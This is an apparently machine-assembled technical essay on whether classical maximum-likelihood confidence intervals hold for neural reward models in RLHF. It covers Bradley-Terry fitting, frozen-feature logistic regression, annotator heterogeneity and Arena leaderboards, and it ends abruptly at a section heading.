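# Do classical statistical guarantees hold for neural reward models?

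## Reward models and the classical theorem about their error

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Companies that build chatbots use it in place of human judges. Engineers fit it to people's comparisons of a limited number of answers. It then scores the far larger number of answers that a language model produces during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Errors in the scores affect the finished chatbot, so their size matters.

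For about a century, statisticians have had a theorem on maximum likelihood estimation that gives a standard error and a confidence interval for every estimate in simpler models. The theorem requires, among other conditions, a fixed number of parameters, a correct model and a unique best fit. A network with billions of weights does not clearly meet any of them.

### Architecture and training

A language model ends in an output layer, which turns the network's last hidden state (a vector of some thousands of numbers that encodes the text so far) into one number for every word fragment in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a linear head, a vector of weights $w$ whose inner product with the hidden state is the score. If $\phi_\beta(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the end of prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $\beta$ stands for the weights of the network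 below the head, then

$$r_\theta(x,y) = w^\top \phi_\beta(x,y), \qquad \theta = (w, \beta).$$

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study on summaries of Reddit posts, starts the head from random weights and the rest of the network from a model already trained to write summaries. The design has hardly changed since. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this linear head as the default, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts one on a language model with 72 billion parameters. Training normally adjusts $w$ and $\beta$ together.

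The training data are comparisons. A labeler reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. To connect the picks with the scores, developers adopt the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

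A difference of 0 means a coin flip, a difference of 1 a preference of 73%, a difference of 3 one of 95%. For $n$ comparisons in which $y_{w,i}$ beat $y_{l,i}$, the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),$$

and the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the parameter value that makes this sum as large as possible, that is, the value under which the observed comparisons are most probable. The usual training loss is the same sum, averaged and with its sign reversed. In its objective, then, reward modelling is textbook maximum likelihood, and this is why anyone would expect the classical theorem to have a bearing on it.

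The logistic curve is an assumption about how people disagree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of premises that leads to it. Every answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's utility and always picks the answer with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the biases for the two answers follows a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Thurstone's 1927 model, which has slightly different probabilities. Nothing in the psychology of labelers singles out the logistic version, and Sun and colleagues attribute its popularity to empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

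The likelihood contains rewards only as differences. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, and since both answers in a comparison normally belong to the same prompt, one can go further and add any function $c(x)$ of the prompt:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_0) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0).$$

A reward of 3.1 therefore means nothing by itself, and an error bar on a reward model has to describe a difference in reward. Comparisons within prompts also cannot show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Developers set the overall level of the scores by convention. OpenAI's summarization study shifts them so that the human-written reference summaries average zero, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, does the same with its labelers' demonstrations. In *Reinforcement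 Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude that the data can determine only those directions of the head's weights $w$ that change some reward difference.

### The classical theorem

Duchi (2021), in *Basics of asymptotic normality in estimation*, states the result in its standard form. Let $n$ independent observations come from a distribution $P_{\theta_0}$, one member of a smooth family indexed by a vector $\theta$ of $p$ numbers, and let $\hat\theta$ approach $\theta_0$ as $n$ grows. Then

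$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0) \;\to\; N\big(0,\; I(\theta_0)^{-1}\big).$$

The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in large samples it follows a bell curve whose width depends on the Fisher information $I(\theta_0)$, the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the true parameter. High curvature means that nearby parameter values predict visibly different data. The lecture slides *MLE Asymptotic Normality* (2024) show that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $P_{\theta_0}$ and a nearby $P_\theta$, a standard measure of how easily the two can be told apart from data, is approximately $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top I(\theta_0)(\theta-\theta_0)$.

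For the Bradley-Terry model the information has a simple form. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the reward difference in a comparison and $g$ for its gradient with respect to $\theta$. Then

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta_\theta))\; g g^\top\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is 0.25 when the two answers have equal rewards and 0.045 when their rewards differ by 3, so a lopsided comparison contributes little.

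The proof is short, and each condition of the theorem enters at a definite point. Let $\ell_n(\theta)$ be the average log-likelihood. It begins with the score equation: at a maximum in the interior of the parameter space the gradient vanishes,

$$\nabla \ell_n(\hat\theta) = 0.$$

This assumes that the likelihood has a maximum at some finite $\theta$ and that the optimizer has reached it. If training stops early, the gradient at the stopping point is generally not zero, so the first step of the argument fails.

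Next comes a Taylor expansion around the truth:

$$0 = \nabla \ell_n(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla \ell_n(\theta_0) + \nabla^2 \ell_n(\theta_0)\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0).$$

Dropping the higher-order terms is valid only if $\hat\theta$ is already close to $\theta_0$. Duchi assumes this and remarks that proving it is often the hardest part. It fails if two parameter values give the same distribution, because no amount of data can then distinguish them, which is why the theorem requires a unique maximum. The argument also relies on a fixed number of parameters $p$. The neglected terms vanish as $n$ grows if $p$ is constant, but if $p$ grows with $n$, so does the number of neglected terms, and their sum can be comparable to the terms that the expansion keeps.

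The central limit theorem then applies to $\nabla \ell_n(\theta_0)$, which is an average of $n$ terms with mean zero. Multiplied by $\sqrt n$, it tends to a normal distribution with some covariance $J$. This step assumes the data are independent. If the comparisons come in correlated clusters, the average varies more than it would with $n$ independent comparisons.

It remains to solve for the error. The matrix $-\nabla^2\ell_n(\theta_0)$ settles down to the expected curvature $H$, and if $H$ has an inverse,

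$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0) \approx H^{-1}\sqrt{n}\,\nabla \ell_n(\theta_0) \;\to\; N\big(0,\; H^{-1} J H^{-1}\big).$$

When the model is correct, $J$ and $H$ both equal $I(\theta_0)$ and the product reduces to $I(\theta_0)^{-1}$. When real preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the two matrices generally differ and $\hat\theta$ converges to a value that is not a true parameter. Separately, the inverse may not exist. If changing $\theta$ in some direction leaves every reward difference unchanged, the information in that direction is zero and the variance is infinite. Fixing the level of the rewards removes one such direction, but a deep network has many more.

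Nobody wants an interval for a single network weight. The delta method carries the result over to quantities of interest. For a smooth function $h(\theta)$, such as the reward difference between two particular answers, $h(\hat\theta) - h(\theta_0) \approx \nabla h^\top(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$, so that the variance of $h(\hat\theta)$ is about $\nabla h^\top I^{-1}\nabla h / n$. The Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus a normal quantile times this standard error:

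$$h(\hat\theta) \;\pm\; 1.96\,\sqrt{\nabla h^\top I(\hat\theta)^{-1}\nabla h \,/\, n}\,.$$

### One hundred comparisons of two answers

Suppose 100 different judges each compare the same two answers to one prompt, and 70 prefer the first. The only parameter is the reward difference $\Delta$. The score equation gives $\sigma(\hat\Delta) = 0.7$, so $\hat\Delta = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Each comparison contributes information of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, for a total of 21. The standard error is therefore $1/\sqrt{21} = 0.22$, and the 95% interval for $\Delta$ is 0.42 to 1.27, which corresponds to a 60% to 78% probability that a judge prefers the first answer. Halving the width of the interval for $\Delta$ would take 400 comparisons.

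The delta method also gives this standard error. The win rate of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.046, and multiplying that by the slope of the log odds at 0.7, which is $1/0.21$, gives 0.22. The interval, however, depends on the scale. A Wald interval computed directly on the win rate runs from 61% to 79%. For win rates near 0 or 1, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends Wilson's formula over Wald's because it has better coverage. In this example, Wilson's interval of 60% to 78% agrees with the one from the log odds.

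Coverage is the share of repeated datasets in which an interval contains its target. If we repeatedly collected 100 new judgments and computed a 95% interval from each set, 95% of those intervals should contain the true difference. This percentage describes the procedure, not the probability that the particular range from 0.42 to 1.27 contains the true difference. The problem is small enough that we can calculate the coverage exactly. If the true difference is 0.85, the interval contains it whenever the first answer wins between 61 and 79 times, which happens in about 96% of datasets.

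The interval in the example would be too narrow if the 100 judgments came from ten people who each judged the same pair ten times. Under the premises of Sun and colleagues, an annotator's choice is deterministic, so each person's nine repeats add no information. The effective sample size is then 10, the standard error is 0.69, and the correct interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.2. The formula with $n = 100$ would still give 0.42 to 1.27.

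With very few judgments, there may be no finite estimate to put an interval around. If judges prefer the first answer 90% of the time and only five of them vote, all five prefer it in 59% of datasets. The likelihood then keeps rising as $\Delta$ goes to infinity, so no finite $\Delta$ maximizes it. With a single comparison, there is never a finite estimate.

### Leaderboards and reward models

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, shows visitors answers from two anonymous language models and asks which is better. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one coefficient per language model, and fix one coefficient at zero. The site shows some pairs more often than others to reduce the number of votes needed, so they weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair. They compute confidence intervals from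 large-sample theory, using the version with $H^{-1}JH^{-1}$, which holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the later leaderboards, also computes its intervals from a closed formula.

The setting suits the theorem. Sun and colleagues cite about 130 language models and 1.7 million comparisons, which is more than 26,000 per model. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. The intervals are therefore narrow. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), lists one model at 1505 points, plus or minus 4, after 72,099 votes. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, 4 points equal a reward difference of 0.023, compared with a half-width of 0.43 for the interval from 100 comparisons.

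In reward modelling, answers take the place of players, and Sun and colleagues point out that each answer is typically compared with only one other, once. This gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ random comparisons. If every answer had its own free score, the estimates would go to plus infinity for each winner and minus infinity for each loser. Developers also need scores for answers that no one has compared, which a leaderboard never has to supply. Sports analysts have long handled a similar problem by predicting a new team's strength from its composition or funding. The score becomes a function of features, so comparisons of different answers all help estimate the same parameters. In a reward model, those parameters are the network's very many weights.

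The InstructGPT reward model has 6 billion parameters and was trained on 33,000 prompts. A labeler ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a much larger dataset of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, for models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the dimension ratio, written $p/n$ or $\kappa$, which is the number of fitted parameters divided by the number of comparisons.

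| Fit | Parameters | Comparisons | $p/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, as cited by Sun and colleagues | 129 | 1.7 million | 0.00008 |
| Arena, November 2026 | 426 | 9.2 million | 0.00005 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, largest model and dataset | 13 billion | 64,000 | 200,000 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 6 billion | 0.2 to 1.2 million | 5,000 to 30,000 |
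| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, largest model, curated pairs | 8 billion | 26 million | 300 |

The ratio has fallen considerably, partly because language models now judge some pairs in place of people. When a model makes the same mistake on thousands of pairs, its judgments are not thousands of independent observations. Human rankings have a milder form of this problem. The InstructGPT team found that comparisons within one ranking were so correlated that the reward model overfit after a single pass over the shuffled pairs. They fixed the overfitting by treating all comparisons from a prompt as one unit of training, but this does not make the comparisons independent.

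The score equation also fails to hold in practice, because developers deliberately stop training before they reach the maximum that the theorem describes. Lambert reports that they most commonly train for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, and the Nemotron-Cascade team tried longer schedules but got their best results from a single pass. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a network reaches the global minimum of its loss, and they include the shortfall as an extra term in their analysis. They prove that, for networks that score fixed text embeddings, the error in the predicted preference probabilities tends to zero if the shortfall is small enough and the true reward is smooth enough. This result gives a rate but no limiting distribution, so it does not provide a confidence interval. The rate is also very slow. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks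 like $n^{-(1+\alpha)\beta/((1+\alpha)\beta+d)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the embedding and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (here a smoothness index, not the network's weights) describe the regularity of the true preferences. With $\beta = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 4096$, the exponent is about $-0.001$.

Researchers have taken five positions on whether classical guarantees hold for neural reward models, and for which quantity. The first group holds that the theorem applies unchanged once the network's features are frozen and only the linear head is fitted. A second gives up on individual rewards and claims valid intervals for averages, treating the network as a nuisance function, which must be estimated but is not itself the target. A third group, of statisticians, keeps the likelihood and corrects its formulas for a dimension ratio that does not vanish. A fourth holds that a full network has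 no classical limit to correct. A fifth, more empirical group would measure the uncertainty instead of deriving it, by resampling the data, comparing several trained models, or checking scores against fresh human labels.

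## The view that the theorem applies once the network's features are frozen

Statisticians in the first group take most of the network out of the estimation problem. They run each prompt and answer through a language model once, store the last hidden state $\phi(x,y)$, and from then on treat $\phi$ as a known function. With these frozen features, the only unknown is the linear head $w$. Write $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_0)$ for the difference between the features of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

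$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top z),$$

which is logistic regression without an intercept, one of the most familiar models in statistics.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

Freezing the features cuts the number of parameters from billions to thousands, and that number stays fixed as a developer collects more comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B, two of Meta's open models. The gradient of a reward difference with respect to $w$ is the feature difference $z$, so the Fisher information matrix is invertible as long as the feature differences vary in every direction. The negative log-likelihood is convex, so an optimizer cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one, and a developer can run the fit to convergence with little compute instead of stopping after one pass. The main remaining assumption is that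 the model is correct.

We can treat $\phi$ as known even though a network learned it, because the network learned it from other data. A language model acquires its hidden states by predicting text, typically before anyone collects the comparisons. Given the finished network, $\phi$ is a fixed function and only the comparisons are random. The theorem then holds conditionally on $\phi$, just as we can run a regression on blood pressure without a theory of how engineers designed the pressure gauge.

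Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out the theory on this basis. For $n$ comparisons and $p$ features they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1n \textstyle\sum_i \big((\hat w - w^*)^\top z_i\big)^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{m}\sqrt{\frac{p + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB}},$$

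provided the matrix of squared feature differences has an inverse. The left side is the typical error in the reward differences of the collected pairs. $L$ and $B$ are upper limits on the lengths of the feature vectors and of $w$, and $m$ is the value of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ at a reward difference of $LB$. The bound holds at every sample size, but it is too loose to serve as an error bar. At $LB = 5$ the factor $1/m$ is already 150, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. For usable intervals one needs the normal approximation.

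Zhu and colleagues also show that the estimate is asymptotically normal, for rankings as well as pairs. This holds even if a developer splits each ranking into correlated pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, provided that $n$ counts rankings instead of pairs and the variance takes the form $H^{-1}JH^{-1}$, with $J$ computed from the summed gradient of each whole ranking. Using a likelihood for the complete ranking (the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers) gives a smaller asymptotic variance. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with three features and rankings of four or nine answers, it also gave smaller errors, and the advantage grew with the length of the ranking.

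The same information matrix can guide data collection. A comparison adds the most information when $z$ is large and the outcome is uncertain, so a developer can look for pairs of answers that differ in their features but have similar estimated rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that choose batches of comparisons to maximize the determinant of the accumulated information. They add that these methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good those approximations are for deep networks.

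### The same formula without freezing

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, use the formula to choose answers for labelers to compare, but they do not freeze anything. They work with direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model itself on comparisons and defines the reward through its probabilities:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = b \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

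Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $b$ is a constant. $\theta$ contains every weight. Their theorem has the classical form, with $z$ replaced by the difference between the gradients of the two rewards.

Feng and colleagues assume that some $\theta^*$ reproduces the true reward exactly, that $\hat\theta$ converges to it, that the gradient at $\hat\theta$ vanishes faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and that the information matrix has an inverse. With frozen features, all but the first follow from convexity and sufficiently varied feature differences. For a full network, they are the hard part of the problem. The theorem also implies that the tuned model falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order $p/n$, which is small only if comparisons far outnumber weights, whereas the experiments used an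 8-billion-parameter model and 161,000 prompts. PILAF did better than ordinary sampling in those experiments, reaching the final rewards of the rival methods with about 40% less training, but they measured the tuned model's quality, not the accuracy of the normal approximation.

### Annotators who differ in reliability

The most complete treatment of intervals for frozen features is by Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They drop the assumption that all annotators follow the reward equally closely. An annotator with characteristics $u$ (age, education, experience with chatbots) has a scale $s_\gamma(u)$, which the paper calls rationality. The annotator's utility for an answer is the reward times this scale, plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such noises is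 logistic, so

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(s_\gamma(u)\, w^\top z\big).$$

A scale of 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. For a reward difference of 1, an annotator with scale 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, one with scale 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with scale 0 picks it 50% of the time. A negative scale means the annotator tends to prefer the worse answer.

Since scale and reward enter only as a product, one could double every reward and halve every scale without changing a single probability. Liu and colleagues rule this out by writing

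$$s_\gamma(u) = \psi_0(u) + \gamma^\top \psi(u),$$

where $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions and $\psi_0$ has a fixed coefficient of 1. That anchors the scale.

The likelihood is convex in $w$ for fixed $\gamma$ and convex in $\gamma$ for fixed $w$, but not in both together, so part of the convenience of logistic regression is gone. The algorithm alternates between the two. With $t_i = 1$ if the annotator chose $y_1$ in comparison $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat P_i$ for the current predicted probability, each round takes the two steps

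$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta_1}{n}\sum_i (t_i - \hat P_i)\, s_\gamma(u_i)\, z_i, \qquad \gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \frac{\eta_2}{n}\sum_i (t_i - \hat P_i)\,(w^\top z_i)\, \psi(u_i),$$

and the second step already uses the new $w$. Reliable annotators therefore pull harder on the reward, and pairs with a large reward difference say more about who is reliable.

The guarantees rest on a list of conditions:

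- The reward is exactly linear in known, bounded features, and the scale is exactly linear in known, bounded functions of $u$.
- The dimensions of $w$ and $\gamma$ stay fixed as $n$ grows.
- The comparisons are independent draws from one distribution.
- The feature differences and the annotator characteristics vary in every direction, and the information matrix for $w$ still has an inverse after a correction for the unknown $\gamma$.
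- The two blocks of parameters interact only weakly in the curvature of the likelihood.
- The algorithm takes small steps and starts close enough to the true parameters.

Under these conditions, the squared error after $T$ rounds is at most a term that shrinks geometrically in $T$ plus a term of order $1/n$. If $T$ grows fast enough that $n\rho^T \to 0$ for a certain constant $\rho < 1$, the algorithm's output has the same normal limit as the maximum likelihood estimate. This improves on the textbook theorem, which concerns the exact maximum, because that maximum may never have been computed. The number of rounds required is also modest. If $\rho$ were 0.9 and $n$ were 10,000, about 130 rounds would bring $n\rho^T$ down to 0.01. A good starting point is harder to guarantee, because nobody knows the true parameters.

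For the reward of a single answer with features $\phi$, the theorem gives

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\hat w^\top\phi - w^{*\top}\phi\big) \to N\big(0,\ \phi^\top V \phi\big), \qquad V = \big(I_{ww} - I_{w\gamma} I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1} I_{\gamma w}\big)^{-1}.$$

The blocks $I_{ww}$, $I_{w\gamma}$ and $I_{\gamma\gamma}$ are parts of the joint information matrix. The subtracted term is the information lost because $\gamma$ is unknown, and it can only widen the interval. Replacing $V$ by its estimate $\hat V$ gives the 95% interval

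$$\hat w^\top \phi \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\phi^\top \hat V \phi / n}.$$

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, but the condition on the feature differences makes an interval for a single reward possible. If some combination of features depended on the prompt alone, it would cancel in every $z$, and the information matrix would have no inverse. Assuming an inverse excludes such combinations and so fixes the level of the rewards. However, hidden states encode the prompt as well as the answer, so some combinations may well hardly differ between two answers to the same prompt. The estimate of a single reward is very uncertain in those directions.

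### The simulation

Liu and colleagues test the intervals on artificial data in which prompts and answers are random numbers. The reward has three features, the scale has two unknown coefficients, and the model is correct by construction. They draw 200, 400 or 600 comparisons, fit the model, compute intervals, and repeat this 2,000 times. Average coverage for the parameters is 0.958, 0.948 and 0.952 at the three sample sizes. The table shows coverage for the rewards of four prompt-answer pairs, with the average interval length in brackets.

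| Prompt, answer | 200 comparisons | 400 comparisons | 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4 | 0.943 (0.419) | 0.923 (0.275) | 0.951 (0.224) |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.917 (0.770) | 0.922 (0.511) | 0.953 (0.417) |
| 1, 1/4 | 0.932 (0.904) | 0.922 (0.596) | 0.949 (0.488) |
| 1, 1/2 | 0.917 (1.688) | 0.923 (1.125) | 0.953 (0.921) |

With 600 comparisons, the intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time, as intended. With 200 or 400, coverage is mostly below 95%. Over 2,000 repetitions, chance moves an estimated coverage by only about 0.005, so an estimate of 0.92 reflects a real miss rate of about 8% instead of 5%. The interval lengths also show that the large-sample formula is not yet quite accurate at 200 comparisons. Tripling the data from 200 to 600 should shorten an interval by a factor of 1.73, but the reward intervals shrink by factors of 1.83 to 1.87.

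Even a correct model with five unknowns needed more than 400 comparisons, or over 80 per unknown, before reward coverage reached 95%. The simulation also tests intervals only for parameters and single rewards, not for the difference between two rewards, which is the interval a user of a reward model needs.

### The PRISM application

PRISM is a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models. Liu and colleagues keep only the first turn of each conversation and turn the ratings into 42,306 comparisons, with the higher-rated answer as the winner. They use 80% of these for training and the rest for choosing settings such as the learning rate. The features come from OPT-1.3B, a 2022 language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and have dimension 2,048. The annotator characteristics include age, gender, education, religion, location, fluency in English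 and familiarity with language models.

That leaves about 17 training comparisons per reward parameter, against 40 to 120 per unknown in the simulation. The dimension ratio is about 0.06, which is small but not negligible. The comparisons are also not independent, because each person supplies 28 on average, and the ratings of three answers yield three pairs, the third of which often follows from the other two. Training ran for 20 passes in batches of 32, whereas the theorem covers steps on the full dataset.

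According to the fitted scales, people aged 55 to 64 are more consistent than the baseline group (coefficient 0.283, interval 0.277 to 0.289), and so are people who are somewhat familiar with language models (0.203). People who are unsure whether they have ever used one directly are less consistent (−0.079). The intervals look too narrow. For men, the coefficient is 0.053 (interval 0.050 to 0.057). Each comparison adds at most a quarter of its squared reward difference to the information about this coefficient, so an interval that tight would need typical reward differences of at least 5 or 6 in the training data, even if every annotator were a man. In the two examples the paper prints, the differences are 0.02 and 1.5.

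The authors then use the reward model to compare two chatbots, Zephyr-7B-beta and Dolly-v2-7B, on the 805 prompts of AlpacaFarm, a standard test set. For every prompt they compute a 95% interval for the reward difference. They count a win for Zephyr if the interval lies above zero, a loss if it lies below, and a tie if it contains zero. In one example, both models review a science fiction film and receive rewards of 0.494 and 0.472. The interval runs from −1.138 to 1.183, so the result is a tie. In the other, a user asks for a Bloody Mary recipe, and the rewards are 1.445 and −0.101. Zephyr wins because the interval runs from 0.384 to 2.708.

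When each tie counts as half a win, Zephyr's overall win rate is 50.373%, so it won only six more prompts than it lost. Liu and colleagues present this result to illustrate the method, not to judge which model is better. Because ties pull the win rate toward 50%, the result depends heavily on the width of the intervals.

Nobody knows the true reward of a film review, so coverage cannot be observed directly in this application. One could have tested it indirectly by taking the 2,048 real features, picking a plausible $w$, generating artificial choices from it, refitting the model and counting how often the intervals contain the chosen values. The paper does not include such a test, and its only evidence for coverage is the simulation with three reward features.

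### The variance of a reward difference

The intervals in the two examples have almost the same half-width, 1.16, although one concerns film reviews and the other cocktails. The formula behind them may explain why. For the variance of the estimated difference between answers with features $\phi_1$ and $\phi_0$, Liu and colleagues use

$$\frac{\phi_1^\top \hat V \phi_1 + \phi_0^\top \hat V \phi_0}{n},$$

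the sum of the variances of the two estimated rewards. They argue that the answers come from different language models and are therefore independent given the prompt.

That is the wrong kind of independence. Once the two answers are on the table, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_0$ are fixed vectors. The only random quantity in the estimated difference is $\hat w$, and both rewards use the same $\hat w$. The difference is $\hat w^\top\phi_1 - \hat w^\top\phi_0 = \hat w^\top z$ with $z = \phi_1 - \phi_0$, so its variance is approximately

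$$\frac{z^\top V z}{n} = \frac{\phi_1^\top V \phi_1 + \phi_0^\top V \phi_0 - 2\,\phi_1^\top V \phi_0}{n}.$$

The published formula lacks the last term, which is twice the covariance of the two estimated rewards.

The error is obvious when the two answers are identical. In that case $z = 0$, so the estimated difference is zero for any $\hat w$ and its variance is zero. The published formula gives $2\phi^\top \hat V\phi/n$, which is positive. For answers that are not independent, the paper gives an upper bound, the square of the sum of the two standard errors. This bound is valid for any pair of answers, but for identical ones it equals $4\phi^\top \hat V\phi/n$, twice the value from the formula.

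An example from Zhu and colleagues shows how large the discrepancy can be. Suppose two answers have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. They differ only in the second feature, so comparing them provides no information about the first feature's weight. Suppose also that other data determine the first weight poorly and the second well, with $V$ diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The variances of the two rewards are then $101/n$ and $100/n$, and the published formula gives $201/n$ for the difference. The correct value is $1/n$, because the uncertainty about the first weight cancels. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting a common reference vector from all features before measuring uncertainty.

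Two answers to the same prompt probably share much of their hidden state, so the covariance in the PRISM application is likely positive, which would make the published intervals too wide. If the estimated rewards for the two Bloody Mary recipes have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.9, the correct half-width is 0.37 instead of 1.16, and the interval would run from about 1.18 to 1.91. Other pairs among the 805 could change from ties to wins or losses. A negative covariance would make the published intervals too narrow.

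A single substitution corrects the interval and leaves the theorem unchanged. The paper's proof for a single reward works for any fixed vector in place of $\phi$, so using $z$ gives the correct interval, $\hat w^\top z \pm 1.96\sqrt{z^\top \hat V z/n}$.

### What freezing leaves out

Even the corrected interval covers only uncertainty in the head, meaning how far $\hat w$ may be from the best $w$ for one set of features. A different language model would supply different features and a different reward. Nothing guarantees that people's preferences are linear in the last hidden state of OPT-1.3B or of any other network. If they are not, the fit converges to a linear approximation, and more data shrinks the interval but not the gap between the approximation and the truth. Suppose the gap for some pair of answers equals one standard error. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true difference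 in reward about 83% of the time. With four times the data, the gap is two standard errors and coverage drops to 48%. With sixteen times the data, coverage drops to 2%.

More importantly, this view overlooks that developers rarely freeze the features when they train reward models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's features could still change during reward training, and that they hold $\phi$ fixed to keep the theory simple. Liu, Shi and Sun describe end-to-end training as the usual practice. The features then depend on the same comparisons as the head, so the argument that they come from other data no longer works.

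The formula for $V$ shows what is missing. Liu and colleagues subtract a term from the information about $w$ because the coefficients $\gamma$, fewer than 40 in the PRISM application, are unknown. If training also adjusts the network weights $\beta$ below the head, the same logic calls for subtracting

$$I_{w\beta}\, I_{\beta\beta}^{-1}\, I_{\beta w},$$

and for adding the effect of errors in $\beta$ on the features themselves. For OPT-1.3B, $\beta$ has over a billion entries. With far fewer comparisons than weights, any estimate of $I_{\beta\beta}$ from the data is singular, so the correction cannot even be computed.

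Part of the argument holds if a developer trains the whole network on one half of the comparisons, freezes it, and refits the head on the other half. The features are then fixed with respect to the second half, and they suit the task better than those of a model trained only to predict text. But the interval then applies to the refitted head, which is fitted to fewer comparisons than a production model would be, and it does not account for how much the features would change with a different first half.

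Zhu and colleagues leave open the problem of constructing valid confidence bounds for features that change slowly during training. Liu, Shi and Sun, two of whom also worked on the PRISM analysis, reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 survey. They write that valid inference "remains largely open" under three complications: developers may choose new comparisons based on earlier results, prompts may be very unevenly distributed, and annotators may differ from one another.

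## The view that the theorem applies to averages, with the network as a nuisance

Developers rarely freeze the features, so statisticians in the second group accept that the whole network is trained. They estimate an average over many prompts rather than the score of a single answer. One such average is the share of prompts on which people would prefer a new chatbot's answer to an old one's.

### Weights, single rewards and averages

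The network's weights are the least promising target because they are not unique. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weight vector but does not change any score.

The reward difference between two particular answers is the value of an unknown function at one point. Usually nobody has compared those two answers, so it can be estimated only from comparisons of similar ones. To avoid bias as the data grow, a flexible estimator must rely on comparisons of increasingly similar answers. It therefore uses a shrinking share of the data, and its error falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

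A win rate is a single number to which every comparison can contribute. Call a language model a policy when we treat it as a rule $\pi(y\mid x)$ that gives each answer $y$ a probability, and let $g(x,y,y')$ be the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. The win rate of $\pi$ over a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[g(X,Y,Y')\big], \qquad Y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid X),\quad Y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid X).$$

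If judges compared new answers from the two policies, $\theta$ would be an ordinary proportion, and its interval could be computed without a network. But a developer who has just trained $\pi$ often has only old comparisons, in which both answers came from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A network $\hat g$ then has to estimate the preference probabilities for the new answers. If the network is a reward model, $\hat g$ is the logistic function of a reward difference, but the argument below works for any $\hat g$.

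### Correcting the plug-in estimate

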